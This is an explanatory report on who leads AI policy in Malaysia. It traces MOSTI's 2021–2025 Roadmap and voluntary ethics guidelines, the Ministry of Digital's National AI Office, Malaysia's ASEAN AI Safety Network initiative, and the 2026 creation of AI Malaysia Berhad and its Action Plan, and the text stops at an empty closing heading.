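# Who leads AI policy in Malaysia: the science ministry, the Ministry of Digital and the National AI Office

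## The science ministry's roadmap and voluntary guidelines, 2021 to 2024

The Ministry of Digital leads government policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in Malaysia. It works mainly through AI Malaysia Berhad, a government company launched in July 2026, which describes itself on its *About NAIO* web page as the national lead agency for AI. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) led AI policy before the Ministry of Digital. MOSTI wrote the Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021–2025 (the Roadmap) and issued the voluntary National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (AIGE) in September 2024.

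### Ministries, agencies, companies and statutory bodies

A Malaysian prime minister can create a ministry, or move a subject between ministries, without a vote in Parliament. The King appoints ministers on the prime minister's advice under Article 43 of the Federal Constitution, and can set their titles, departments and duties by order under the Ministerial Functions Act 1969. The Ministry of Digital was created this way in December 2023. Responsibility for AI could therefore pass between ministers without a change in the law.

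The bodies in this history differ mostly in what they can make other people do:

- A ministry has a minister who sits in cabinet and answers to Parliament. The minister can table bills and can use whatever powers existing Acts give to the office.
- "Agency" is a loose word for a body that works under a ministry. It may be a government department, a company or a statutory body, and its powers depend on which of these it is.
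- A government-owned company exists under ordinary company law ("Berhad" in a name marks a limited company). It can hire staff, sign contracts and run programmes, but it cannot license, inspect or fine anyone unless an Act says so.
- A statutory body owes its existence to its own Act of Parliament, which can give it powers to license, investigate and penalise. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, the telecoms and online content regulator, is an example.

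MOSTI had only a ministry's ordinary powers over AI, because no AI law gave it more. It could publish plans, fund research and try to persuade others.

### Three ministers and two dates

Khairy Jamaluddin led the science ministry (MOSTI) from March 2020 to August 2021, followed by Adham Baba until November 2022. Chang Lih Kang has led it since December 2022.

The Roadmap began under Khairy. Asia Society dates the drafting to between December 2020 and March 2021, and the acknowledgements in MOSTI's *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025* (2021) list him as minister. The government fell in August 2021, and in the next cabinet Khairy swapped jobs with the health minister, Adham, who signed the Roadmap's foreword. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MOSTI National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025* gives the adoption date as 1 December 2021.

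Adham publicly launched the Roadmap on 9 August 2022, together with plans for electronics, blockchain, advanced materials and robotics, according to MOSTI's *Strategi Pelan Hala Tuju Teknologi Bagi Membangunkan Ekosistem, Inovasi dan Keupayaan Pengkomersialan* (2022). Bernama's *MOSTI launches five Technology Roadmaps* (2022) reported that all five aimed to reduce dependence on foreign technology and labour. Because of this launch date, official timelines, including AI Malaysia's, list a plan dated 2021 under August 2022.

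Because of the delay, the Roadmap launched with less than five months left in the first of its three phases, which covered 2021 to 2022. The deadlines for some first-year targets had already passed. Chang, who took over four months after the launch, was responsible for most of the implementation.

### What the Roadmap proposed

A team mostly from Universiti Teknologi Malaysia (UTM), a public university, wrote the Roadmap with the ministry and PIKOM, the technology industry's association. They began with a survey of 173 organisations. About 58% had taken no steps towards rules or an ethical framework for AI, and just under half had no AI committee or task force. The team also concluded that government agencies planned their AI projects separately and that nobody coordinated them.

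The Roadmap sets out six strategies: AI governance, research and development, digital infrastructure, talent, public awareness and adoption, and a national "innovation ecosystem" linking government, universities, industry and society.

The governance strategy matters most to the question of who leads. Its main proposal was an AI Coordination and Implementation Unit, which the team described as the "apex government body on all matters related to AI". The unit would arbitrate AI issues nationwide and report directly to the MOSTI minister. It would first set up a foresight committee and then, on that committee's advice, form working committees on subjects such as research, ethics and law. The team listed six conditions for the plan's success, including an empowered unit that could outlast changes of government.

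According to the International Science Council (2025), MOSTI established a National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee to coordinate and monitor the Roadmap. That role sounds much weaker than the power to settle disputes between ministries. When the government opened a central AI office in December 2024, it placed the office under the Ministry of Digital.

The targets were numerous and very uneven in scale. By 2025 the Roadmap was to have:

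- introduced 200,000 children and teenagers to AI, and trained 87,500 educators in it
- retrained 50,000 workers, plus 133,000 technicians and skilled labourers
- brought 80% of businesses, about 875,000 small firms, onto cloud computing
- delivered 11 national projects, including a supply-chain system for palm oil, automated exam marking, vaccine distribution and predictive maintenance for public transport.

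The budget looks small by comparison. The team budgeted RM60.4 million for the ecosystem strategy, including RM50 million for the national projects, and proposed ring-fencing RM10 million, then another RM15 million, for AI research. The economic goal was to raise the growth rate by 30%. That figure comes from a 2018 estimate that AI could add 1.2 percentage points to baseline growth of 4.4%, which is an increase of about 27%.

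MOSTI's results by 2025 are harder to establish because the published accounts tend to name projects without discussing the targets. myForesight's *AI Governance and Innovation* connects the Roadmap with work under MOSTI on language models suited to Malaysian culture and to particular fields. Malaysia also joined the international committee that writes technical standards for AI, and the country's standards department formed a national counterpart in 2023. MOSTI published the ethics guidelines in 2024, but still listed poor infrastructure in parts of the country, a shortage of AI skills and the lack of a regulatory framework among the barriers in them.

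The plan was also soon out of date. Its drafting ended more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and *Charting a cohesive national strategy for AI* (2024), an article on the website of the investment promotion authority, MIDA, argued that generative AI had made an update necessary. It also became less clear which ministry owned the plan. In June 2025 the deputy digital minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, presented the Roadmap as one of his own ministry's three AI initiatives, while acknowledging that MOSTI had developed it. Bernama (2025), which reported his remarks, gave the Roadmap's dates as 2016 to 2030, which do not match any in the document.

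### The 2024 guidelines

The Roadmap had called for a code of AI ethics and named Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC), the agency that promotes digital industry, to lead the work, but MOSTI produced AIGE itself. TechNode Global reported that MOSTI worked with UTM, other universities, government agencies and industry. The foreword also thanks civil society organisations and professional bodies. Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof launched the guidelines on 20 September 2024 and presented them as a commitment to safe and ethical technology (The Edge Malaysia, 2024). The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, attended the launch, according to a second report (The Edge Malaysia, 2024).

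The editing was loose. At least one copy in circulation of MOSTI's *National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics* still has reviewers' comments in the body of the text. One of them complains that the meaning of the principles varies from section to section, and asks for a single clear explanation of each. The complaint is fair. The fullest version of the seven principles runs as follows:

1. Fairness. Developers should design systems to avoid bias or discrimination, taking account of differences such as age, gender, religion and ethnicity.
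2. Reliability, safety and control. Systems need thorough testing and must fail safely, and humans must keep ultimate control, above all where lives are at stake.
3. Privacy and security. Developers should obtain consent for personal data where necessary and protect the data throughout the system's life.
4. Inclusiveness. AI should benefit everyone, with attention to vulnerable groups and to diversity among the people who build it.
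5. Transparency. Organisations should disclose that AI plays a part in a decision, what it is for, what data trained it and how they maintain it. People must be able to challenge the result.
6. Accountability. Developers, owners and operators answer for whether the system works properly and lawfully.
7. Pursuit of human benefit and happiness. AI should improve people's lives, and human oversight should protect their autonomy.

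MOSTI then addresses three audiences. It asks users only to protect their personal data, keep their skills current and not rely on AI alone. The same part contains a more ambitious list of consumer rights, worded like a statute although the document has no legal force. Consumers "must" have the right to know when an algorithm uses their data, to object and receive an explanation, to deal with a human instead, to have data deleted, and to seek compensation, including as a group.

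Under MOSTI's guidelines, policymakers should turn the principles into working policy by checking AI projects against existing law, giving named people responsibility, auditing systems and measuring their effects. Policymakers here include both public officials and companies that set rules for their own suppliers. MOSTI also suggested a feasibility study for an independent national advisory agency on AI.

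Under MOSTI's voluntary guidelines, developers, designers and suppliers should use representative data, test for bias, explain how their systems reach results and keep monitoring them after release. If contractors object that the client's contract requires none of this, MOSTI advises them to negotiate responsible-AI clauses into the contract or, failing that, to set an example in-house.

A bank's loan-scoring system shows what following AIGE would involve. MOSTI's Roadmap also uses loan applications as an example in its fairness principle, which calls for the same recommendation to everyone in similar financial circumstances.

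The supplier would first check whether the past loans in the training data represent the people likely to apply, and whether old lending habits had disadvantaged some groups. Before using the model, the bank would compare its results for applicants with similar incomes and debts across gender, age, religion and ethnicity. It would not use the system while unexplained gaps remained. The bank would tell each applicant that software scores the form, and for what purpose, and would obtain consent to use their personal data. Rejected applicants would receive reasons and could ask for a review by a loan officer with real authority to overturn the score. A named manager would be accountable for the results, and the bank would repeat the tests as its customers changed.

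If the bank does none of this, AIGE gives the applicant no claim against it. She would have to rely on existing law, such as the Personal Data Protection Act 2010, which governs consent and access to her data, or complain to the central bank, which supervises lenders under its own legislation.

### Chang's case for voluntary guidance

At the launch of AIGE, Chang said he wanted industry to have a reference before the government introduced new laws, and that companies should treat the guidelines as "a discipline to adhere to", according to The Star's *AIGE to serve as initial reference for industries, AI players* (2024). He hoped that parts of AIGE would eventually become law but expected this to take time. The law firm Skrine also understood him to be offering guidance while the government developed legislation (*National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics Launched*). Another firm, Rahmat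 Lim & Partners (2024), described AIGE as not legally binding "at this juncture".

Companies face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, an objection raised in November 2024 at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur of 30 to 40 officials, academics, company representatives and civil society members. The rapporteur, Hakim Norhashim, recorded in *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #2* that AIGE was not enforced as hard law and that participants wanted its principles turned into specific rules of conduct for each sector. MOSTI acknowledges in AIGE that statutes are enforceable and carry sanctions, while guidelines play a complementary role.

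In May 2025, amid concern about scams that use AI, Chang had no timetable for an AI law, though he called one "our eventual goal". He said that all the industry players his ministry had consulted had agreed to follow AIGE, Malay Mail's *Science minister says no AI law for now* (2025) reported. The Vibes' *AI Governance Guidelines set as interim regulatory reference* (2025) reported the same position. Free Malaysia Today's *No plans yet for law on misuse of AI, says minister* (2025) reported his view that enforcement could rely on the Communications and Multimedia Act and the Penal Code to deal with any problem that arose.

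That answer works for scams, because a fraudster who clones a voice commits fraud whatever tool he uses. It works much less well for the bank, which may run a model that treats similar applicants differently without deceiving anyone. An agreement by industry to comply also means little unless someone checks, and Chang did not name anyone to do so.

Later guidance has added detail but remains voluntary. AI Malaysia's *Practical Guide* helps organisations weigh risks before they adopt AI, and its AI Code of Ethics, published in July 2026, helps them apply AIGE's seven principles. The Ministry of Digital is preparing a binding law.

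### MOSTI's part in 2026

MOSTI has kept the AI work closest to its older responsibilities for research, technology development and the supply of scientists and engineers. In June 2026 its deputy secretary-general, Ruziah Shafie, said that talent had replaced infrastructure as the main obstacle to Malaysia becoming a creator of technology. The ministry's foresight study for 2025 to 2040 lists AI among ten priority fields, and the ministry aims to reach 1.15 million participants through its National Science Week programme, according to Astro Awani's *Cabaran utama negara pembangunan bakat teknologi, bukan lagi infrastruktur* (2026).

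Chang, still the minister in October 2026, worries that AI is driving students away from science because they expect it to take the jobs. He cited an industry estimate that Malaysia needs about 50,000 skilled engineers, while its universities produce some 5,000 engineering graduates a year (Astro Awani, *AI bukan alasan jauhi STEM, sebaliknya buka peluang baharu*). In August he had argued that the country must develop its own AI solutions as well as adopt other people's (Xinhua, *Malaysia must go beyond mere AI adoption, develop technological solutions*, 2026). Adham Baba set much the same aim, to move from using technology to producing it, when he launched the Roadmap four years earlier.

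## The Ministry of Digital and the National AI Office, December 2023 to 2025

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim created the Ministry of Digital in a cabinet reshuffle on 12 December 2023 by splitting the Ministry of Communications and Digital in two. Fahmi Fadzil, who had led the combined ministry, kept communications, and Anwar brought Gobind Singh Deo back into the cabinet to run the new ministry. On 12 December 2024, Anwar launched the National AI Office (NAIO) under Gobind's ministry. MOSTI had published its ethics guidelines three months earlier, and its Roadmap had a year left to run.

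### Why Anwar split the ministry, and what Gobind received

Anwar said the government had been communicating poorly with the public and needed a minister who could concentrate on communication. He also called digital transformation a separate challenge, and mentioned new data centres and new interest in AI (Wong, 2023, *Anwar explains why KKD is split into separate Communications and Digital ministries*). A week earlier, the Malaysian utility YTL Power and the chipmaker Nvidia had announced AI supercomputers in the state of Johor, an investment that Anwar put at RM20 billion.

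The next day, Fahmi made the more practical argument that digital work was scattered across the government, as Wong reported in *Fahmi* (2023). MOSTI looked after start-ups, while MDEC, under Fahmi's own ministry, helped them once they began to grow. The trade ministry handled digital investment, and MyDIGITAL Corporation, the office that coordinated the national digital plans, reported to the economy ministry.

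The new ministry ended up with two departments and five agencies, which the Ministry of Digital's *Background* page lists:

- the National Digital Department (JDN), which plans and coordinates online government services and was previously MAMPU, a modernisation unit in the Prime Minister's Department
- the Department of Personal Data Protection, which enforces the data protection law
- MDEC
- MyDIGITAL Corporation, a company founded in September 2021
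- CyberSecurity Malaysia, a technical agency
- Digital Nasional Berhad, the state-owned 5G network company
- MYNIC, which manages the .my internet domain.

The Cabinet took some weeks to settle the list. In early 2024 it also returned MIMOS, the microelectronics institute then in charge of the national digital ID project, to MOSTI, and left the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission with Fahmi, according to SAYS's *Several Government Agencies Are Now Under The Purview Of The Digital Ministry*.

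The decision on the commission matters for AI because neither Chang nor Gobind administered the Communications and Multimedia Act, which Chang later pointed to as a way to deal with misuse of AI. Gobind did gain control of data protection, which applies to companies that feed personal data into AI systems.

### Gobind's career and agenda

Gobind is a lawyer who studied at the University of Warwick and Lincoln's Inn. He entered Parliament in 2008 as the member for Puchong, near Kuala Lumpur, and moved to the neighbouring seat of Damansara in 2022. He was Minister of Communications and Multimedia under Mahathir Mohamad from May 2018 until the government fell in February 2020. Early in that job, he said the government would repeal the Anti-Fake News Act, which its predecessor had just passed. In March 2025, he became national chairman of the Democratic Action Party, one of the main parties in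 Anwar's coalition.

Gobind summed up his digital agenda as "ICT", for infrastructure, cyber resilience and talent. Twentytwo13's *As Digital Ministry turns one* quoted him calling his department a "start-up" ministry, because he first had to find it an office and staff. The ministry's best-known AI project in its first year was *AI untuk Rakyat* ("AI for the people"), an online course that more than a million Malaysians had joined by December 2024. Bernama's *AI Awareness Programmes Key Agenda For Digital Ministry This Year* (2025) reported that Gobind said in January 2025 that awareness programmes, run through NAIO, would be the ministry's main agenda for the year.

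The ministry's early legislation dealt with data and security. It amended the Personal Data Protection Act to require data protection officers and breach notification, and helped the national cybersecurity agency bring in the Cyber Security Act 2024. On the evening of NAIO's launch, the lower house passed the ministry's Data Sharing Bill, which covers the exchange of data between government agencies. None of these laws regulates AI itself, although AI systems depend on the data they cover.

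### How the National AI Office began

The Cabinet approved NAIO on 28 August 2024, which the ministry treats as the office's founding date. In September, Gobind expected it to start work in November. Anwar launched it in Kuala Lumpur on 12 December, with RM10 million from the 2025 budget.

Anwar said at the launch that NAIO could help "conceptualise, plan, research, coordinate, and implement". He also wanted Malaysians to develop their own software, so that Western or Eastern perspectives alone would not shape the data AI generates. Gobind talked about practical uses of AI, such as helping fishermen find fish and farmers raise their yields. Both speeches are in MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Launches National AI Office (NAIO)* (2024).

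NAIO's first head was Shamsul Izhan Abdul Majid, known as Sam Majid, who was in charge of its programme and had been chief technology and innovation officer at the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission. MyDIGITAL Corporation, whose chief executive was Adrian Marcellus, housed the office and helped with its administration. The ministry planned to "incubate" NAIO there for 12 months, so it could start work before anyone had decided what kind of body it should become.

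Before the launch, Sam told journalists that NAIO was not the gatekeeper of AI in Malaysia. Companies therefore did not need its permission to build or sell AI systems. Chapree (2024), in *National AI Office officially opens its doors*, added "for now", because Marcellus had said that NAIO's long-term structure would be decided during the incubation period. It might become a stand-alone agency or a statutory body with regulatory power.

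NAIO described itself as "the central authority for advancing the nation's AI agenda", and the description is still on an AI Malaysia page. Other ministries were supposed to work with the office, but no Act gave it authority over them or over companies. Promotion was also a large part of its job. The Ministry of Digital's *Transformasi Digital* (2025), a report card on the first year, said NAIO's importance lay in making Malaysia an AI hub and the main destination for AI investment in the region.

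According to the Ministry of Digital's *Mesyuarat Pertama Kumpulan Kerja NAIO, Mendorong Kepimpinan AI Malaysia*, NAIO set up seven working groups whose members included industry veterans, researchers and Malaysians living abroad. The groups covered sovereignty, regulation and policy, security, governance and ethics, safety, talent, and advice. Meanwhile, ministries responsible for fields such as transport, health and agriculture formed "centres of excellence" under their own officials to find problems that AI might solve, as The Sun's *Newly formed National AI Office ramping up integration of artificial intelligence* reported.

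The incubation took much longer than planned. NAIO was still inside MyDIGITAL in June 2026, 18 months after the launch, according to W.Media's *Malaysia's National AI Office to be empowered on July 28* (2026). That July, the government made it a permanent body in the form of a company, rather than the statutory regulator that Marcellus had mentioned as a possibility.

### The seven deliverables

NAIO had 12 months to produce seven things. Most were late.

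1. AI Technology Action Plan 2026–2030, the successor to MOSTI's Roadmap. NAIO opened a public consultation with a short questionnaire on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministry of Digital's *NAIO Invites Public Input For National AI Action Plan* (2025). By early August it had also held four sessions with officials, companies and academics, The Sun Daily's *Malaysia advances AI strategy with NAIO discussion series for 2030 action plan* (2025) reported. The ministry was still developing the plan in December and finalising it in March 2026, so it missed both its deadline and the start of the period it covers.

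2. AI Adoption Regulatory Framework, to promote ethical and sustainable use. The Ministry of Digital (2025) included an "Adaptive AI Regulatory Framework" in a list of what it had achieved by its second anniversary. Six months later Gobind said that the country's AI governance framework was still in the drafting stage.

3. Acceleration of AI Technology Adaptation, meaning wider use of AI in the main sectors. This was a programme more than a document. In August 2025 Gobind told Parliament that NAIO had identified 55 uses of AI and that work on them was under way, according to Twentytwo13's *Fifty-five use cases identified to drive AI adoption across sectors in Malaysia* (2025). They included traffic prediction and radiology.

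4. AI Code of Ethics. The voluntary code came out in July 2026, about seven months late.

5. AI Impact Study for Government. The study covered 28 ministries and was in its final phase in August 2025, but the ministry did not list a finished version among its achievements that December.

6. National AI Trend Report, a survey of how far selected sectors had got with AI. It does not appear in the December list either, nor in Twentytwo13's account of the progress Gobind reported to Parliament.

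7. Datasets related to AI technology, to help ministries design programmes for particular groups. By August 2025 NAIO was finalising a draft AI Data Readiness Handbook. A handbook can help agencies prepare their data, but it is not itself a dataset.

The ministry's claims make the AI ethics code hard to date. Its report card for 2024 counted one AI code of ethics as already produced, although that entry seems to refer to NAIO's *Practical Guide*. In its anniversary list of December 2025, the ministry said it had introduced an AI ethics code. But in March 2026, in the Ministry of Digital's *My-AI Standards To Anchor Trusted AI Development And Address Deepfake Risk* (2026), Gobind described the code as still in development. The regulatory framework has a similar history, although the ministry may have been using similar names for different documents. It would be safer to read "introduced" in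 these lists as meaning that work had reached some stage, and to look for the document itself.

In its first year, NAIO could show the most progress in AI adoption. To mark its first 100 days, the National AI Office (2025) announced that a partnership with Google Cloud had extended AI tools to more than 400,000 civil servants in 23 ministries, 201 agencies and three state governments. It also said officers were saving an average of 3.25 hours a week.

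The first of these figures counts people who were given access to the tools, many of whom may rarely have used them. The time saving comes from a 2024 report by JDN, and NAIO opened only in the last three weeks of that year. Gobind also told Parliament that the AI sector had attracted RM3.29 billion of approved investment between January and June 2025, which could create 6,920 jobs. That money came under Malaysia Digital, a wider initiative to attract technology companies, and it is hard to tell how much of it depended on NAIO.

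The missed deadlines are less surprising given that a new office with RM10 million had to write a five-year national plan, a regulatory framework and an ethics code in the same year. It was also running adoption projects and helping to organise a regional summit. Because of the delay, Malaysia had no finished national AI plan in force for at least the first months of 2026, after MOSTI's Roadmap expired at the end of 2025.

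### Two ministries with AI documents

At the launch of AIGE in September 2024, Gobind said that MOSTI's guidelines and NAIO would "move in tandem". He called the guidelines a "code of ethics" that the country needed to build trust, according to Twentytwo13's *New AI governance and ethics guidelines necessary to build cyber trust*. Three months later, NAIO listed an AI code of ethics among its deliverables.

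The Ministry of Digital issued another set of guidelines before that code was ready. Its *Launch Ceremony Of The Public Sector Artificial Intelligence (AI) Adaptation Guidelines* (2025) announced that JDN had launched AI guidelines for the public sector, written with MDEC, on 27 February 2025. From then on both ministries had AI guidance in force, and the audiences overlapped because JDN's guidelines were for civil servants and AIGE also covered public officials.

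The work divided roughly as follows by the end of 2025:

| Subject | MOSTI | Ministry of Digital |
|---|---|---|
| National plan | Roadmap, 2021–2025 | Action Plan, 2026–2030 |
| Ethics | AIGE's seven principles | Guidance on putting the principles into practice |
| AI in government | AIGE's advice to policymakers | JDN's public-sector guidelines and NAIO's projects with ministries |
| Research | Research funding and MIMOS | Adoption and commercial use |
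| Law | No AI bill | Data laws, and drafting of an AI bill |

A public hospital planning to use AI to read X-rays in mid-2025 would have dealt with several of these bodies. MOSTI, through the AIGE, told it to test the system for bias and keep a human in control. JDN's guidelines covered it as part of the public sector, and NAIO was already working with the Health Ministry on AI in radiology. But MOSTI, JDN and NAIO could not have stopped the hospital from using a poor system. The Personal Data Protection Act would not have helped much either, because it does not apply to the federal and state governments. The hospital would have answered to the Health Ministry, as it did on other matters.

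Officials and journalists noticed the overlap. Fahmi gave as one reason for having a digital ministry that digital work was scattered across government, including at MOSTI. A year later, Twentytwo13 wrote that some people were still confused about the new ministry's role because its initiatives seemed to overlap with those of MOSTI and the communications and economy ministries. This admission is more significant because the article was otherwise a warm tribute to Gobind and his team.

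NAIO's ethics code eventually reduced the duplication because it builds on AIGE's principles instead of replacing them, according to the office's *Voluntary Artificial Intelligence (AI) Code Of Ethics (AICE)* page. This left the Ministry of Digital in charge of applying MOSTI's principles.

In June 2026, Anwar made it clearer which of the two ministries leads AI policy. He launched Malaysia Digital 2030, an economic plan that names the Ministry of Digital as the lead agency for turning Malaysia into an AI-powered nation, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia launches digital action plan to drive AI growth* (2026).

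### Malaysia's year as ASEAN chair

Malaysia chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2025. The chair rotates each year, and the country holding it hosts the leaders' summits and can promote a few projects of its own. Malaysia's main AI project was a regional safety network, which it made one of its Priority Economic Deliverables for the year.

ASEAN adopted a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, and its digital ministers approved an expanded version and a Responsible AI Roadmap in January 2025. Gobind attended that ministers' meeting in Bangkok, where the agenda included AI governance, cybersecurity, privacy rules for cross-border data and a planned agreement on the digital economy, according to the Ministry of Digital's *AI, Cybersecurity and Digital Innovation Key Focus Areas* (2025).

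On 12 August Anwar opened the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit in Kuala Lumpur, which NAIO and MyDIGITAL coordinated. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, announced there that members were drafting a declaration to establish the ASEAN AI Safety Network "under Malaysia's leadership" (Kao (2025), in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). He hoped the leaders would adopt the declaration at their 47th summit in October. The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) reported that the network would begin rolling out by early 2026.

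The leaders adopted the declaration on schedule in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, with Anwar as chair. They reaffirmed a shared interest in realising AI's potential while reducing its risks, according to ASEAN (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists the ten existing members as implementers, but not Timor-Leste, which became the eleventh member at the same summit.

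The network, known as ASEAN AI Safe, is meant to support existing ASEAN bodies, notably the meeting of senior digital officials and a working group on AI governance. It will pool expertise, guide policy, spread good practice and work with universities, companies and civil society, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) adds research and training. This work is useful, particularly for members with few AI specialists, but none of it involves inspecting companies or overruling governments.

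The declaration also does not require ASEAN members to pass any AI law. It is a political commitment, not a treaty that members must ratify, and ASEAN has no court or regulator to enforce it. The earlier guide and roadmap are also non-binding. Malaysia therefore took on no new legal duties from its year as ASEAN chair, and the other members can keep whatever AI rules they prefer.

Malaysia secured a continuing role in the network. It planned to put a formal proposal to the digital ministers' next meeting, in January 2026, and the ministers endorsed the declaration there. On 17 January, Gobind announced that the network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026).

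## AI Malaysia and the people in charge in 2026

On 28 July 2026, Anwar launched AI Malaysia Berhad, the permanent company that replaced NAIO. At the same event, the government unveiled the National AI Action Plan 2026–2030 and announced the Malaysia AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe). AI Malaysia's chief executive, Arzumy Md Yusof, started on 23 November. Later that week, MDEC appointed a new chief executive, Adrian Marcellus, who had led MyDIGITAL Corporation when it took in NAIO.

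### Why NAIO became a company

Gobind said in June 2026 that making NAIO a permanent institution would give it authority to oversee and coordinate AI affairs, according to Bernama's *NAIO Set To Be Officially Institutionalised On July 28* (2026). AI Malaysia describes the change as a move from planning to delivery. NAIO had laid the foundations, and the government wanted a body with a broader mandate to carry out the Action Plan. The government also expected a permanent institution to attract specialists and form lasting partnerships more easily.

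AI Malaysia lists six functions:

1. Strategy, policy and foresight: planning the long-term direction of AI policy.
2. Implementation: coordinating the Action Plan across ministries and industries, monitoring progress and sorting out problems that involve several ministries.
3. Governance: strengthening safety and trust so that organisations adopt AI responsibly.
4. Partnerships: working with industry, universities, ASEAN and other governments.
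5. Capability: developing talent and AI literacy.
6. MY-AISafe: evaluating AI systems and working on safety standards.

NAIO had already done some of the work in the first five areas, so the safety institute is the clearest addition.

The legal change is modest. AI Malaysia can hire people and buy services in its own name, but NAIO could presumably already do both through MyDIGITAL, which is also a government company. The main gains are probably that AI Malaysia has its own board, can manage its own staff and money, and can offer recruits jobs that should outlast an incubation period.

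AI Malaysia is not backed by an Act, so it cannot make a business register an AI system, hand over test results or withdraw a dangerous product. Its authority over ministries is also limited. If the Health Ministry ignored its advice about a project, AI Malaysia could take the matter to Gobind, who could raise it in Cabinet.

AI Malaysia's *AI Governance & Policy* page lists five Acts that may apply to AI, including the Copyright Act 1987 and the Online Safety Act 2025, but AI Malaysia enforces none of them. NAIO issued a consultation paper proposing a central AI authority on 10 July, less than three weeks before the launch, according to Rahmat Lim (2026). Parliament would have to pass the planned AI Governance Bill before such an authority could investigate companies or give them orders.

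The company is called permanent, but a later government could close it or merge it with another body without asking Parliament to repeal a law, because no Act created it. MOSTI's Roadmap called for a coordinating unit that could outlast changes of government, and AI Malaysia has no legal guarantee that it will.

### Aireen Omar, Arzumy Md Yusof and the four months between

Aireen Omar chairs AI Malaysia's board, which first met on 11 September, more than six weeks after the launch. The board approved a charter and interim rules on who in the company may make which decisions. Aireen said the next day that the board would be more than a passive observer. She wanted the company to move fast and produce real economic and social results, according to Awani's *Tadbir urus AI perlu pacu, bukan halang inovasi* (2026).

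In a statement after the meeting, AI Malaysia listed its current priorities as the Bill, setting up MY-AISafe and coordinating the Action Plan. It also argued that governance and safety should make innovation easier, because businesses and government bodies adopt AI more readily when they trust it.

The company is continuing several NAIO projects, including the voluntary ethics code, a primer on AI governance for company boards, the study of AI's impact on the public sector and the handbook on preparing datasets.

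Arzumy was chief executive of Fave Asia Technologies and chief technology officer of Fave Group, which belongs to the payments company Pine Labs. He was also on the founding teams of Billplz, a payments company, and SAYS, a news site. Awani's *AI Malaysia lantik Arzumy Md Yusof sebagai Ketua Pegawai Eksekutif* reported that under him AI Malaysia would focus on AI governance, AI safety and the AI economy.

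His experience seems most useful for the third of these. He has built digital businesses and led technology teams in several countries, and Aireen expects him to widen the company's network at home and abroad. For governance and safety he will probably depend more on the ministry's lawyers and on whoever MY-AISafe recruits.

It is unclear who ran the company day to day between 28 July and 23 November. The September statement quoted only Aireen, and the report of Arzumy's appointment called him the "new" chief executive without naming a predecessor or an acting head.

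It is also unclear what became of Sam Majid, NAIO's first head. He still held the post in April 2026, when he spoke to The Star, and EIN Presswire's 8 June press release, *Sam Majid Tells on RegulatingAI Podcast* (2026), gave him the same title. Neither the September statement nor the November report mentions him.

### The Action Plan

AI Malaysia's *National AI Action Plan 2026* fact sheet divides the plan's 28 national initiatives into two groups. Fourteen "Impact Engines" each deal with a sector, such as healthcare, manufacturing, financial services, cities or public services. The other 14, called "Foundation Enablers", cover what every sector needs, including talent, research, data, computing power and governance.

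The plan also has five pillars, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*: talent, policy, digital and data infrastructure, digital trust, and strategic investment. Despite its name, the policy pillar is mostly about commercialising research, and rules for AI come under digital trust.

The National AI Office (NAIO) circulated an earlier draft, *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan 2030*, for comment until 30 November 2025. The draft used the same five headings, but only to organise the foundation enablers. It covered the sectors in a separate part, and NAIO chose them either for their likely economic return or for their benefit to the public.

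The draft also set out six projects that would start first and show results within 18 months:

- AI for medical diagnosis, with a shared set of clinical data
- a plan for the AI technology that selected cities would use
- an AI interface for some online government services
- a worldwide search for AI talent
- "AI Growth Zones"
- a governance framework, including an AI Act.

If the government kept that timetable and counted from the July launch, the results would be due by January 2028.

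AI Malaysia has published three main targets:

- AI should add 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points to economic growth each year, or roughly RM13 billion to RM20 billion.
- It should create 300,000 to 500,000 new AI-related jobs.
- Malaysia should rank in the world's top 20 for AI readiness by 2028 and the top 10 by 2030.

The growth target is ambitious. If the economy would otherwise grow by 4.5% a year, AI would have to raise the rate to between 5.3% and 5.7%. The top of that range is a gain of 1.2 percentage points, the same figure that MOSTI's Roadmap took from a 2018 estimate, so the government's hopes for AI have changed little since before ChatGPT.

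The jobs target depends on what counts as "AI-related", which the fact sheet does not define. In April, Sam Majid said Malaysia had about 3,000 AI professionals and needed 30,000, according to The Star's *Four years for AI excellence* (2026). The target is at least ten times the 30,000 he said were needed, so most of the jobs would have to involve using AI rather than building it. Malaysia Digital 2030, the wider plan that Anwar launched a month before the Action Plan, has its own target of 500,000 high-value jobs, Xinhua reported. Many jobs could count towards both targets.

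Sam also said that 69% of micro, small and medium-sized businesses knew about AI but only 26% had adopted it, because of cost and a lack of technical expertise. This suggests that another awareness campaign would do less for them than cheaper tools or technical help. At the launch, Anwar announced three months of free access to premium AI tools for young people who complete the *AI untuk Rakyat* course, with a target of 100,000 people. That may help some future employees, but a small factory would still have to pay for a system and find someone to run it.

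The ranking is the easiest target to check, once the government says which ranking it means. The fact sheet does not name one, and several organisations publish AI readiness rankings that measure different things.

AI Malaysia's fact sheet gives no budget for the 28 initiatives, and the investment pillar refers only to a combination of public and private money. For 2027, the Ministry of Digital is concentrating on the digital ecosystem, local technology talent and a "future-ready workforce", according to The Star's *Digital Ministry pushes AI nation goal under Budget 2027* (2026). The budget passed by voice vote in late November, but the ministry's broad aims do not show how much money will go to AI Malaysia or to any initiative in the Action Plan.

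### MY-AISafe: announced, but still in development

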